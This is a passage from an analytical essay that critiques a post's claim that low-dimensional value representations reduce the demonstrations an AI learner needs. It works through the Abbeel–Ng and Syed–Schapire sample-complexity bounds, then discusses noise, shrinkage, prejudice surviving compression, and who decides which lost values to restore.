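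The post supports this with a formula from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner watches an expert and tries to do as well as the expert by the expert's own unknown standard, which is a weighted sum of $k$ known features. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert's total reward if the number of demonstrations $m$ satisfies

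$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\big(\epsilon(1-\gamma)\big)^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how far ahead the learner looks, and a value of 0.99 corresponds to roughly 100 steps. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 120 million demonstrations for 10 features and 21 billion for 1,000. This confirms the post's arithmetic, which gives 20 billion examples and a reduction of about 200 times (more exactly, 177).

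The post's interpretation of the formula is wrong. Abbeel and Ng prove that this many demonstrations is enough, but the post treats the number as the minimum. The post also describes the tolerance of 0.1 as 10 per cent, but $\epsilon$ is an absolute amount. Total reward can reach $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so 0.1 is a thousandth of the maximum, and a tolerance of 10 per cent would be $\epsilon = 10$.

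The saving largely disappears in a later analysis. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) prove a similar guarantee for a different algorithm, and their guarantee includes the number of features only inside the logarithm. They believe the same is true of Abbeel and Ng's method. The table shows the results of both formulas, ignoring other sources of error.

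| Formula and tolerance | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, 0.1 | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Abbeel and Ng, 10 | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| Syed and Schapire, 0.1 | 108 million | 191 million |
| Syed and Schapire, 10 | 11,000 | 19,000 |

By the later formula, a hundred times as many dimensions raises the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of only 1.8. In practice, learners may need far fewer demonstrations than the formula gives. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm came close to an expert's performance in a grid world with 64 features after a few demonstrations. It needed fewer still when the researchers specified which features carried any reward, so the post is probably right that fewer dimensions help, but by far less than a factor of 200.

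Both formulas also assume someone has given the learner the right list of features. If the mourning custom isn't on the list, extra demonstrations can't add it. The bottleneck must also be wide enough for everything that matters. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (Todorov and Sabatelli, 2026) gives a guarantee, in a simplified reinforcement learning setting, for bottlenecks with more dimensions than the structure being learned, but nobody knows how many dimensions human values have.

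The post proposes measuring how well a model predicts people's choices as the number of comparisons grows, and looking for the point where improvement slows. It predicts that with about ten dimensions, this will happen at around 150 comparisons. But average accuracy could level off while the model is still missing a rare value, as can also happen when developers choose the number of dimensions in a reward model.

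A commenter on the post objects that having few directions is different from having a short description. A language model may use one direction for "elephant", but a number along that direction would mean nothing to someone who had never heard of elephants. A value that a model represents as one direction may likewise be easy to steer but take a lot of capacity to store.

### Noise, prejudice and who decides

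Discarding faint signals can also make a learner more accurate, because some of them are noise. In the earlier compression example, people's scores for the mourning custom had a variance of 0.25. Suppose the learner can estimate each person's score only from a few erratic choices, with an error variance of 1. Using these estimates unchanged gives an average squared error of 1. Dropping the custom from the profiles and using the average score for everyone reduces the error to 0.25. But keeping a fifth of each person's estimated difference from the average reduces it further, to 0.2, so shrinking a signal is better than discarding it even when it is mostly noise.

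The same holds if the planner doesn't know whether the burial ground is a real concern or a mistake in the data. If the planner thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that residents care about the burial ground as much as about the other services, the best weight for the burial ground is 0.1, which gives it 143,000. Compared with dropping the burial ground, this allocation lowers utility by 0.09 if the concern is a mistake and raises it from −3.80 to −1.23 if the concern is real.

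This reasoning treats a false value only as a waste of money, but a prejudice can also hurt people. If the third item were a fence to keep newcomers out of the parks, giving it even a little money could leave the town worse off than giving it none. Some minority preferences are harmful in this way, so losing them would be an improvement.

However, compression doesn't reliably make that improvement. It ranks signals by properties such as variance, frequency and usefulness for prediction, and none of these separates a custom from a prejudice. A prejudice that millions express is a strong signal and would probably survive, while a small community's mourning custom might not. In Rath and Maliakkal's tests, for instance, pruning made Mistral's answers more stereotyped.

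*Value is Fragile* responds to the objection that human values are only primitive prejudices, which we shouldn't impose on the future. Yudkowsky argues that to change our values for the better, we need a criterion for what counts as better, and that this criterion is itself one of our values. A bit budget doesn't provide such a criterion, but developers provide part of one whenever they choose the training data, the error weights or the people who rate the answers, even if they don't see these choices as moral.

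If a majority decided which lost values to restore, it would repeat the problem of preference collapse, since it may regard an unfamiliar custom as a superstition. The people who hold the custom might instead restore a prejudice, because people seldom recognize their own. Either group would first need to know what the smaller model had lost. A developer could compare its answers with the larger model's and show the differences to people inside and outside the affected communities, though they might well disagree about which losses to reverse.
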